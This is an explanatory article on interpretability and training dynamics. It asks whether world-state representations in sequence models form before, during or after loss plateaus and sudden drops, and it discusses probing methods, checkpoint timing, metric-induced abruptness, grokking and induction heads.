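# Do world-state representations form when the training loss plateaus or suddenly drops?

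## What is being compared: the loss curve and the readable world state

A neural network that learns to predict sequences often encodes the situation a sequence describes, called the world state, as well as which symbols tend to follow which. For example, researchers have found the positions of walls encoded in networks trained on written-out mazes, and the colour of the disc on each square in networks trained on the move lists of board games. A network starts with random weights, so any such encoding must form during training. Researchers want to know whether the moment it forms lines up with any feature of the loss curve, which plots the network's prediction error over training.

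The question is partly of practical interest because every training run already logs its prediction error. Finding a world-state representation requires saved copies of the network, a labelled record of the true world state, and a separate measurement on each copy. If a plateau or sudden drop in the error reliably showed when the representation formed, researchers could skip most of that work.

### The loss curve

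A sequence model works on tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary: word pieces in a language model, coordinates in a maze, squares in a board game. After each token the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training nudges the weights so that the token that actually came next gets more probability. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss. For a sequence of $T$ tokens it is

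$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the network gave to the token at position $t$, given everything before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A probability of one half for the right token costs 0.69 nats, a probability of one hundredth costs 4.6, and certainty costs nothing.

A network that spreads its probability evenly over $V$ tokens has a loss of $\ln V$, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) derives. For the 60 playable squares of the board game Othello, that is 4.09 nats. Training lowers the loss, but seldom to zero, because some tokens are unpredictable. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on lines of sixteen random numbers followed by the sums of neighbouring pairs, modulo 17. A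 network can learn the sums, but the random numbers come from sixteen equally likely values, so their average loss is at least $\ln 16$, or 2.77 nats. A network that got every sum right would still have an average loss of about 1.3 nats per token over the whole line.

The usual training curve plots the aggregate loss, which is the prediction error averaged over all tokens and examples. A world-state representation can lower this loss only through tokens whose prediction depends on the world state. If there are few such tokens, the average combines their improvement with a large amount of unrelated error. Researchers can instead compute a subset loss, which averages the error over selected tokens or examples, but they have to select them in advance.

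Internal measurements need a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one training step. Checkpoints take up storage, so a run saves far fewer of them than loss values. With one checkpoint every 5,000 steps, researchers can only tell when a representation formed to within 5,000 steps, no matter how sharp the loss curve looks.

### The world state and how a probe reads it

Mazes are a convenient example because the world state is small and exactly known. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave each cell of a grid its own token. Each input begins with a shuffled list of connections, which are pairs of neighbouring cells with an open passage between them. The start cell, the target cell and a marker that begins the path come next, and the network then has to produce the route one cell at a time. A wall is implied when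 a pair of neighbouring cells is missing from the list, and the full layout of walls is the world state.

The place to look for that layout is the residual stream. A transformer holds one vector of numbers for each token position, and every layer reads that vector and adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers exchange information through it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update at layer $\ell$ is

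$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output has gone in. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the part labelled MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention is what could carry a connection from early in the list to a position near the end.

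A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on such vectors while the network stays fixed. Ivanitskiy and colleagues collected the vector at the marker that opens the path, the last token before the network must start its route, from many mazes, along with the true layouts. For each of a cell's four sides, they fitted a direction $p$ and predicted a wall when the dot product of $p$ with the vector exceeded 0.5. A six-by-six maze needs 144 probes per layer. All of them use the same vector, which had 256 entries in the larger of the two maze models.

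Decodability is how accurately the probes recover the state, but raw accuracy means little without a baseline. Outer walls are always there, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, so a probe on an outer side can score perfectly by always giving the same answer. In a six-by-six maze with exactly one route between any two cells, 24 of the 144 sides are outer walls and 70 are openings. Probes that always gave "wall" on the boundary and "open" everywhere else would be right 65 per cent of the time, with no information about the particular maze.

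Another objection is that finding the maze inside the network is no great discovery, because the input already contains all of it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) addresses this by counting a world model as learned only if no equally simple function can read the same state directly from the input. The shuffled list mostly meets this condition, because a linear function of the raw tokens can in effect only count how often each cell appears. Those counts carry some information, since a cell that appears once is a dead end with three walls, but they do not show which cells are next to each other in the list, and that determines where the individual walls are.

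The point in training at which a world state counts as readable also depends on the probe and the baseline it is compared with. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves and then probed it for the board. Linear probes misread at least 20 per cent of squares, only slightly better than the roughly 27 per cent they misread in a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer misread just 1.7 per cent at the best layer, while their error on the random network stayed near 26 per cent. Neel Nanda later found a linear encoding of the board in the same kind of model.

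### Readable is not the same as used

High decodability shows that someone can extract the information from the activations, but not that the network's later layers do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, note that a vector can hold leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that decodability and causal effect can differ in either direction in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but swapping in vectors from another image did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the swap did change the answer, although probes recovered little of the count.

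Interventions like that swap provide evidence that the network uses the information. In the Othello work, the researchers altered the activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed, and the network's predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board. Another method subtracts the vector's component along the probe's direction and checks whether predictions get worse. If they do, the network was using the information, provided the subtraction removed nothing else. The network may still use the information even if predictions don't get worse, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

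The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so a representation that no later layer uses does not affect the loss. The world state could therefore be fully decodable for thousands of training steps before the rest of the network learns to use it.

### Plateaus, sudden drops and phase changes

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss barely falls. In Gopalani and Hu's main example, it runs roughly from step 50 to step 150. During the plateau, the network already produces the correct first output, which is a copy of the first input, but it gets most of the sums wrong.

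A sudden drop is a fall in the loss that is short and steep relative to the training before and after it. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, and found that its loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Those 10,000 steps are brief in a run that the researchers followed for 300,000 steps, but they would be a long time in the running-sum task.

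Researchers also speak of phase changes or phase transitions. Chen and colleagues use the term interchangeably with "breakthrough", "break" and "emergence" for any sudden change in a model's behaviour within a brief window. Barez and colleagues also apply it to qualitative shifts in representations, without assuming that these coincide with shifts in behaviour or that either is discontinuous. In this descriptive sense, a phase change is an abrupt change in structure or behaviour during training, and it need not meet the physicist's definition.

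A measure that uses a threshold can jump while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Accuracy is the standard example, and the wall probes also use a threshold. If many dot products rise gradually from 0.45 to 0.55 over the same stretch of training, the decoded maze appears suddenly even though nothing inside the network changed abruptly.

### How grokking differs from a drop in training loss

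Grokking is a rapid gain in accuracy on unseen data long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues named it in *Grokking* (2022), where they trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half changed very little until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level.

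The late change in grokking therefore appears in the test curve, long after the training loss has fallen almost as far as it can. Grokking also requires a fixed set of examples that the network can fit without learning the rule. Gopalani and Hu drew fresh examples at every step, so their training and test losses are nearly identical, and the sudden drop in their curves is not grokking, although it looks similar on a plot. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) likewise excludes cases where training and test loss improve together, with no initial divergence. Papers sometimes use the term more loosely, for any abrupt improvement in generalisation.

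### Before, with, after, or no visible event

Within a single training run, probe accuracy can be measured at every checkpoint and compared with the loss curve. Their relative timing could follow four patterns, each with different consequences for anyone hoping to infer internal changes from the loss.

The representation may form before the drop, while the loss is still flat. Gopalani and Hu saw something related, with attention shifting towards the right input positions during the plateau. If world states behave the same way, a flat loss is no evidence that nothing is forming, and the loss drops only when the network can use what it has already formed. A researcher who looked inside the network only after the drop would then miss the representation forming.

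The loss curve is most likely to work as a substitute for internal measurement if the representation forms during the drop. Chen and colleagues report a match of this kind for grammatical structure in BERT's attention, which appeared abruptly as the loss began its steep fall. But a drop shows only when something changed, not what formed, and many things other than a world state can make the loss fall. The drop would be a usable marker only if drops rarely happened without a new representation and representations rarely formed without a drop, and a single run in which the two coincide cannot establish either condition.

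If the world state formed after the drop, the network would have lowered its loss some other way, perhaps by using surface regularities or memorising the data. Grokking is the familiar example: *ILDR* (2026) describes representations that keep reorganising after the training loss has flattened, sometimes for thousands of steps. Learning can therefore continue while the training loss is low and flat. In grokking at least, the loss on held-out data would still reflect the change when generalisation improves.

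Finally, the representation may form with no visible event in the loss. The change may have been gradual, or it may have been abrupt but affected so few tokens that the average didn't show it. Barez and colleagues write that most transitions are too small to detect from the aggregate curve. A loss computed only on tokens that depend on the world state could separate these possibilities, because it might show an abrupt change that the average dilutes. A measure of the loss landscape's geometry might also separate them, such as the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of low-loss weights around a solution shrinks as the permitted loss shrinks.

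## How to test whether two training curves change at the same time

To tell whether a world state becomes decodable before, during or after a drop in the loss, researchers need to date both events. They choose which checkpoints to save, then fit a probe at each one and score it on held-out examples to get a decodability curve. They apply a fixed rule to find the onset in both this curve and the loss curve, which is the first checkpoint at which the curve passes a stated threshold and stays past it. They then compare the two onsets, repeat the training run with several seeds (different random starting weights), and work out how often the onsets would match by chance. A careless choice at any of these steps can produce a lead, a lag or a match that doesn't reflect what happened in the network.

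### Checkpoint spacing

Checkpoints show only the interval in which a change began. If the loss drops between the last checkpoint where the probe fails and the first where it succeeds, the drop could have come before or after the representation became readable. If two internal measurements cross their thresholds in adjacent intervals, their order is clear, but the time between them could be anything from a few steps to the combined length of both intervals.

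Many studies use Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released with 154 checkpoints per model. The checkpoint step numbers double up to 512, then continue at every multiple of 1,000. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that a score for attention to the previous token rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000 in two Pythia models of different sizes, with no public checkpoint in between. Several related changes followed within the same short stretch of training, and the researchers conclude that observation alone cannot show whether structure or function changed first there.

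The first checkpoint can also come too late. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) tracked which neurons carried 169 programming constructs, but its first checkpoint came 0.2 per cent of the way through training. By then, 167 of the constructs had already settled into a small share of the neurons, so the checkpoints missed the change the researchers had expected to observe.

Since much changes early, a common solution is to start with close spacing and widen it. The schedule in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) lets the gap grow linearly from $s_0$ steps at the start to $s_1$ steps at the final step $t_1$, which puts checkpoint number $n$ at

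$$\mathrm{step}(n) = \frac{s_0\,t_1}{s_1 - s_0}\left(e^{\,n(s_1 - s_0)/t_1} - 1\right)$$

Saving checkpoints at gaps that grow from 100 to 25,000 steps over a million training steps gives 222 checkpoints, including one at step zero. The gap is about 350 steps near step 10,000 and about 2,600 near step 100,000.

Uneven gaps between measurements can distort measures of change, because more change accumulates over a longer gap. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a late spike in one such measure and traced it to a gap of about 1,600 steps that followed one of fewer than 450. They based their timing claim on a different measure. Dividing each change by the length of its gap would remove much of the effect.

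The scale of the horizontal axis also affects how abrupt a change looks. In a run of 143,000 steps, a change between steps 100 and 1,000 fills less than 1 per cent of a linear axis, but about a fifth of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. A slow change from step 50,000 to step 140,000 fills 63 per cent of the linear axis but only 9 per cent of the logarithmic one, where it looks abrupt. Chen and colleagues therefore replotted their BERT results against three alternatives to the step count: the size of the weights, their distance from their starting values, and the approximate length of the path they took during training. The change was abrupt on every axis, so temporarily larger optimiser steps do not explain it.

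### Scoring the probe

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) compares each probe with three baselines. The first is uniform guessing among 40 answers, which is right 2.5 per cent of the time. The second is guessing from the answers' frequencies, which can do better if some answers are common. The third is a probe on the untrained network, which shows how much is readable from the inputs and architecture alone. The researchers also chose which examples to use for fitting and which for scoring before recording any activations, and shuffled the labels 1,000 times to see what scores chance could produce.

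A probe can score well even on an untrained network. In one task from He and colleagues, the probe has to tell whether the recipient is the first or the second name in prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to". Its accuracy on Pythia-6.9B was 92.8 per cent before the model was trained. An onset rule with a fixed threshold of 90 per cent would therefore have wrongly dated the representation to step 0.

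### Turning a curve into an onset

The threshold has to be the same for both curves. Suppose probe accuracy and the loss improvement, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, follow exactly the same logistic curve:

$$y(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t - 10{,}000)/2{,}000}}$$

Suppose the probe's rise and the loss drop follow the same logistic curve, with a midpoint at step 10,000 and a width of 2,000 steps. The curve reaches a level $y$ at step $10{,}000 + 2{,}000 \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, so it crosses 10 per cent at about step 5,600 and 90 per cent at about step 14,400. A researcher who dated the probe's change from its first clear rise, at 10 per cent, and the loss drop from when it was nearly complete, at 90 per cent, would report that the representation led the loss by about 8,800 steps, even though the two changed at the same time.

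Using the same threshold for both curves solves this only if the curves have the same shape. The table adds a steeper curve with the same midpoint.

| Threshold | Step reached, width 2,000 | Step reached, width 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,606 | 8,901 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 14,394 | 11,099 |

The wider curve crosses the low threshold about 3,300 steps before the narrower one, and the high threshold about 3,300 steps after it. A claim about which curve changes first is therefore safer if it holds at several thresholds. Rescaling the loss also requires choosing what counts as 100 per cent, because the loss usually keeps falling until the run stops. If researchers use the total fall, a longer run has a larger total, so the same drop is dated later.

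Requiring a curve to stay past its threshold makes it less likely that noise will be counted as a change. If noise pushes a flat curve past the threshold at 5 per cent of checkpoints, independently, the chance of at least one false crossing in 20 checkpoints is 64 per cent. Requiring the curve to be past the threshold at three checkpoints in a row cuts the chance of a false detection to about 0.2 per cent.

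### Seeds and chance matches

Researchers should compare the onsets of the two changes within each run before averaging across runs. If an abrupt change happens at a different step in each run, the average curve rises gradually, unlike the curve from any single run. Agreement among a few runs is also limited evidence that one change tends to come first. If both orders were equally likely, five runs would all give the same order one time in sixteen.

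The simplest chance baseline is the fraction of checkpoint intervals that the loss drop spans. If the drop spans 3 of 20 intervals, an onset placed at random falls inside it 15 per cent of the time. A match in a single run is therefore weak evidence, and it is weaker still when the drop spans more intervals. This baseline assumes that the onset is equally likely to fall in any interval, which is seldom true. Many quantities in a network change fastest early in training, so two unrelated curves can easily change in the same early window.

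### A worked case: word categories in Pythia

The study by He and colleagues is a good model for these checks, although it concerns word categories, not a world state. They tracked when the rows of Pythia's unembedding matrix came to reflect 35 categories from the lexical database WordNet, such as nouns for animals. Pythia uses this matrix, also called the readout, in the last step of producing a prediction. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of a row with the network's final activation vector gives that token's score.

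They trained a separate probe for each category at each of 32 checkpoints and scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on members and on non-members, where chance is 0.5. They defined a category's onset as the first of three checkpoints in a row at which the score was at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above its value before training. In Pythia-160M, the median score rose from 0.499 to 0.874 over the run, and all 35 onsets fell between steps 128 and 1,000.

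A probe might detect something simpler than meaning, such as how common or how long the words are. To check this, the researchers ran the same procedure on random sets of tokens matched for such properties, and on labels shuffled among similar tokens. By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both baselines, and by step 1,000 all of them did. The probe could also have been fitted on "dog" and scored on "Dog". Keeping all forms of a word in the same set lowered the final median to 0.841 and left the early rise unchanged, but one category never rose above chance, because its earlier success had come entirely from variants of the same words.

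For 33 of the 35 categories, the largest gain between neighbouring checkpoints also fell between steps 128 and 1,000. That stretch covers 3 of the 31 gaps between checkpoints, so each category's largest gain would land there with probability 0.10 if placed at random, and three or four categories would do so by chance. The categories share one matrix and one training run, so the 33 results are not independent, and the stretch is the same one where the onsets had already fallen. Counting gaps is still the cautious choice, since the stretch makes up only 0.6 per cent of the training steps. In Pythia-1B, 33 categories again had their largest gain in a short early stretch, against a chance of 0.13 each, though the researchers did not repeat the random and shuffled baselines there.

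He and colleagues used a more general test of whether six measures of change in the matrix peaked together. They shifted each measure in time by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning, which preserves the shape of each curve but breaks any alignment between them. They repeated this 200 times and compared the real overlap with the shifted ones. In all three Pythia models, the measures peaked together between steps 512 and about 1,600, with p-values of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04. In OLMo-2-7B, a model from another family, the overlap in the best window was not significantly greater than chance (p = 0.12). The same test would work for a loss curve and a probe curve, but it too treats all parts of training as interchangeable.

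### Changes in the network and changes in the probe

Refitting the probe at every checkpoint means that both the representation and the probe change along the curve. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), refitted probes could extract the right output on all eight tasks before the models could produce it. The researchers caution that a trained probe can itself learn part of the mapping.

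Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, instead drew 256 random directions before training and kept them fixed. At each checkpoint, they took the dot product of each direction with the network's activation vector and measured how well the results tracked a property of interest. Because the directions are fixed, any change in that relationship must come from the network. In a stricter version, they removed from both the directions and the activations every component that could affect the output of the final network's output layer, hence "loss-invariant".

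The property was how hard each example would be for the finished network. The researchers trained five networks on each of three vision tasks. In image classification, the squared correlation with eventual difficulty rose over training from 0.011 to 0.189 for a refitted linear probe's predictions, but only from 0.0019 to 0.0023 for the fixed directions. When the task was filling in missing parts of images, it rose from 0.062 to 0.201 for the refitted probe and from 0.0007 to 0.0048 for the fixed directions.

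Decodability can rise greatly even when the information lies along only a few directions, which a fitted probe can find but a random one almost always misses. A flat result from fixed projections is therefore no evidence that a representation is absent, and fixed projections work better alongside refitted probes than in place of them. These experiments don't show how fixed projections behave on world states.

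The network's own readout also changes during training. He et al. took Pythia-1B's activation vector for "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000 and decoded it with two readouts. The readout from that step ranked "is" above "are", while the readout from the end of training ranked "are" higher. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, when the model's own verb predictions were still at chance. The loss depends on the readout, so a delay between a probe's onset and a loss drop may partly reflect the time the readout takes to adapt to the representation.

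### Abruptness that comes from the metric

Comparing the timing of two changes is most convincing when both are abrupt, but a metric can make a gradual change look abrupt. The best-known dispute about this concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the scoring rule often produces the jump in performance between smaller and larger models.

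Schaeffer and colleagues consider an answer of $L$ tokens, each of which the model gets right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the chance of an exact match is $p^L$, and the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. For a five-token answer, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises the exact-match score from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by the number of token errors, the apparent jumps became smooth improvements. Small models that had seemed to score zero also turned out to be above chance on a larger test set. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit.

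The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model. A six-by-six maze has 60 places where an interior wall could stand. If a probe's errors are independent and its accuracy on each wall rises from 95 to 99 per cent, the share of mazes it decodes without error rises from 5 to 55 per cent. If the onset is defined as the point where the probe decodes 50 per cent of whole mazes without error, it comes when accuracy on single walls reaches 98.9 per cent, long after the probe can decode most of the layout.

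The choice of metric can also change the apparent lag between two curves. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) compared when induction heads form with when the behaviours they support appear. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Prediction from context in real text improved at almost the same time as the heads formed, but exact copying, a stricter measure, took 1.27 times as long as the heads to appear.

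Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in their later paper *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested checkpoints of three language models on multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The probability the models gave to the right answer, a continuous measure, showed the same threshold, so the threshold isn't only a product of all-or-nothing scoring. However, Du and colleagues plotted performance against loss, not training time, and performance rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping.

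Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses of single examples and in internal representations during individual runs. They consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Agreement between them makes a fluke of one metric less likely, though related measures like these two can change together for a shared reason.

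*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists system size, along with metrics and the formation of real mechanisms, as a source of apparent jumps. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that fitting an S-shaped curve to one run is far from enough to establish a transition in the physicist's sense. They trained 50 networks per condition on addition modulo a prime and found that the change in the networks' representations became sharper as the prime grew. The data fitted a true transition better than a smooth one that levels off. However, they studied a change that occurs as the share of examples used for training increases, so their result doesn't show whether change is abrupt over training time.

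### Why interventions are stronger evidence

Two curves that change at the same step across many seeds may still share a common cause. In Pythia, the learning rate stops rising at step 1,430, inside the window where He and colleagues saw the readout reorganise, so the schedule might have caused all the changes. Because matching curves can't rule this out, the researchers varied the possible causes separately in small models with 31 million parameters. Halving the warm-up period left the typical step at which readout features peaked unchanged, at 64. Changing only the readout's learning rate moved the peak to step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate and to step 32 at four times the rate. With the slower readout, the model's outputs also took longer to catch up with what a probe could decode. These results are limited, since each setting had a single run and each shift was only one checkpoint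 wide.

The equivalent test for a world state would be to make the representation form earlier or later and check whether the loss drop moves with it. Researchers have come close by suppressing syntactic attention in BERT during training and by ablating features that form during a plateau. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, intervened on the representation in a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. Howe added a training term that pulled together the activation vectors of examples in the same group. Examples in a group shared the correct sum in one condition and the difference $a-b$ modulo 97 in another. In a third condition, the groups were random but had the same sizes.

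Howe counted a run as generalising if its test accuracy reached 95 per cent for three evaluations in a row within 50,000 passes through the training data. With groups based on the correct sum, 22 of 30 runs generalised. So did 14 of 15 runs with groups based on the difference, which needs the same periodic features of the two numbers as the sum does. None of the 20 runs with random groups generalised. The extra term also made the weights larger, but this growth cannot explain the successes, because none of the 15 control runs generalised when Howe imposed the same growth on ordinary training.

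The evidence for blocking generalisation is stronger than the evidence for speeding it up. Ordinary training generalised in all ten runs, so even the correct groups made success less reliable. At the highest strength, the fastest run generalised after 2,000 passes instead of 5,500, but two of the ten runs didn't generalise in time. At lower strengths, the typical run was slower than ordinary training. Holding the weights small as well made all ten runs succeed, typically 8.6 times as fast, but small weights are known to shorten grokking by themselves, so the speedup can't be attributed to the groups alone. Howe measured accuracy on unseen data in one small model, so testing whether forming a representation earlier would also make the training loss drop earlier requires a separate experiment.

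## Syntactic attention structure and induction heads: two cases where the loss shows the change

Two internal changes are well known for showing up in the loss curve. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reported that induction heads form in language models during a short stretch of training in which the loss falls faster than it does just before or after. A year later, Chen and colleagues reported the match described earlier between grammatical attention in BERT and a steep fall in its loss. Both teams also changed when or whether the structure formed and checked what else changed with it, so their evidence is stronger than a correlation between two curves.

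### How an induction head works

An attention head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. The dot products of the current position's query with the keys at earlier positions set the attention weights. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream.

An induction head needs a partner in an earlier layer. Suppose the input is "blue cup red hat blue". The pair of heads produces the prediction "cup" in four steps:

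1. At every position, the earlier head attends to the token just before and copies its identity forward. The vector at "cup" now holds "cup" and also a record that the preceding token was "blue".
2. At the final "blue", the induction head forms a query that matches any key recording "blue" as the preceding token.
3. The key at "cup" matches, so most of the attention goes there.
4. The value at that position carries "cup", and the head's output raises the score of "cup" as the next token.

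The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't carry it out. It computes its keys before any head has moved information between positions, so its key at "cup" would contain nothing about "blue".

To find induction heads, researchers feed the model a random sequence of $n$ tokens twice in a row and compute a prefix-matching score for each head $h$:

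$$\mathrm{PM}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha^{h}(i,\; i-n+1)$$

Here $\alpha^{h}(i,j)$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. With $n = 50$, the token at position 60 repeats the one at position 10, so the score counts the attention from position 60 to position 11. A perfect induction head scores 1. Since the tokens are random, the model can't get a high score by memorising common phrases.

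Olsson and colleagues also needed a measure of what the heads do for prediction. Their in-context-learning score compares the average loss at the 50th token of a text with the average loss at the 500th:

$$\mathrm{ICL} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

A larger score means that the model gains more from the additional 450 tokens of context. (The researchers also write the score with the opposite sign.)

### The bump in the loss

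Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from small ones with only attention layers to full-scale language models. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which for the large models is perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of the run. The in-context-learning score rose in the same window, from under 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4. It then stayed about the same for the rest of training and was similar in models of very different sizes.

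The loss curves had a bump in this window, where the loss briefly fell more steeply. Everywhere else in training the curves kept getting flatter, as loss curves typically do. One-layer models formed no induction heads, gained little in-context learning and had no bump. No scheduled change in the learning rate, warm-up or weight decay coincided with the window.

The researchers then changed the architecture so that induction would be easier to learn. In the modified models, each key is a mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions:

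$$\tilde{k}_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own value of $s$ between 0 and 1, so the key at "cup" can now include "blue" without an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The timing of the induction heads and the bump shifted correspondingly.

In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning. For their full-scale models, Olsson and colleagues had no such results and only about 15 checkpoints per run, so a match in time is weaker evidence there. They also suggest that the models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, in which case induction heads and other mechanisms would appear together without one causing the other.

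### Why an average over all tokens shows it

The aggregate loss falls by the share of tokens affected multiplied by the average improvement on them. If the loss on a tenth of all tokens falls by 1 nat, the aggregate loss falls by 0.1 nats, which is easy to see. If a model learned arithmetic and this lowered the loss by 3 nats on one token in 100,000, the aggregate loss would fall by only 0.00003 nats.

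Induction heads affect many tokens because text is repetitive. When Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of a *Harry Potter* novel at the start and end of the window, most of the changes were on repeated tokens. The model became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The bump is the net effect of many such gains and some such losses.

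Repetition also determines whether induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on text with different amounts of repetition. When more passages contained a repeated word pair, the heads became stronger and their scores rose more steeply, though the start of the rise did not shift significantly. No induction heads formed in models that saw 16 tokens or fewer at a time.

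They then trained 60 models on artificial text, separately varying how often a token recurs and how often the same token follows it when it does. If the same token followed only 10 per cent of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. At 30 per cent or more, heads formed even when only a tenth of positions held a recurring token.

This makes sense because training adjusts the weights to reduce the same average loss that researchers plot, so a mechanism that helps on many tokens strongly affects both the weight updates and the curve. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes direct evidence for this from a language model with three million parameters, in which changing how much selected tokens counted in the loss could accelerate, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads. The paper itself uses a related method in models with 1 and 2.8 billion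 parameters, omitting from the loss the tokens that copying would predict.

### What must be in place before the loss falls

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated why induction heads form so suddenly. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on sequences of five items: a picture of a handwritten character, its label, a second character, its label, and one of the two characters again. The network had to supply that character's label. The researchers assigned labels at random in each sequence, so the network could find the answer only in the context.

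The loss first settled at $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, the value for assigning equal probability to the two labels in the sequence. Accuracy was then 50 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among all five possible labels. The loss then fell abruptly to almost zero as induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent.

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to find out which parts of the circuit caused the delay. Throughout training, they replaced the activations of a chosen part with those of a perfect version and let the rest learn as usual. If the loss then fell smoothly from the start, they concluded that the part still learning had no further interacting components. They did this in a network that used a single second-layer head.

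| Part supplied from the start | Part left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
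| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | A nearly smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential fall |

The circuit therefore has three parts that must work together before the loss can fall: the first-layer head passes on the previous token, the second-layer head matches its query to the right key, and that same head copies the label to the output. Earlier accounts mostly treated copying as easy and focused on the other two parts.

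Three parts that each learn smoothly can produce a sudden drop because their effects multiply. Singh and colleagues show this with a toy model of three vectors, and a version with three single numbers behaves the same way. Let the target be 1 and the network's output be the product $abc$. Then

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

and the equations for $b$ and $c$ have the same form. If all three start at 0.1, each grows at a rate of only about 0.01, because its growth depends on the product of the other two. They take about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5, while the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.38. They need just 1.4 more units to reach 0.9, when the loss is 0.04. If $b$ and $c$ are 1 from the start, $a$ grows at the rate $1-a$, and the loss falls exponentially with no plateau.

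This also explains how the data affected the timing. Adding more characters to tell apart slowed only the learning of matching, while adding more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Either change delayed the drop in the loss.

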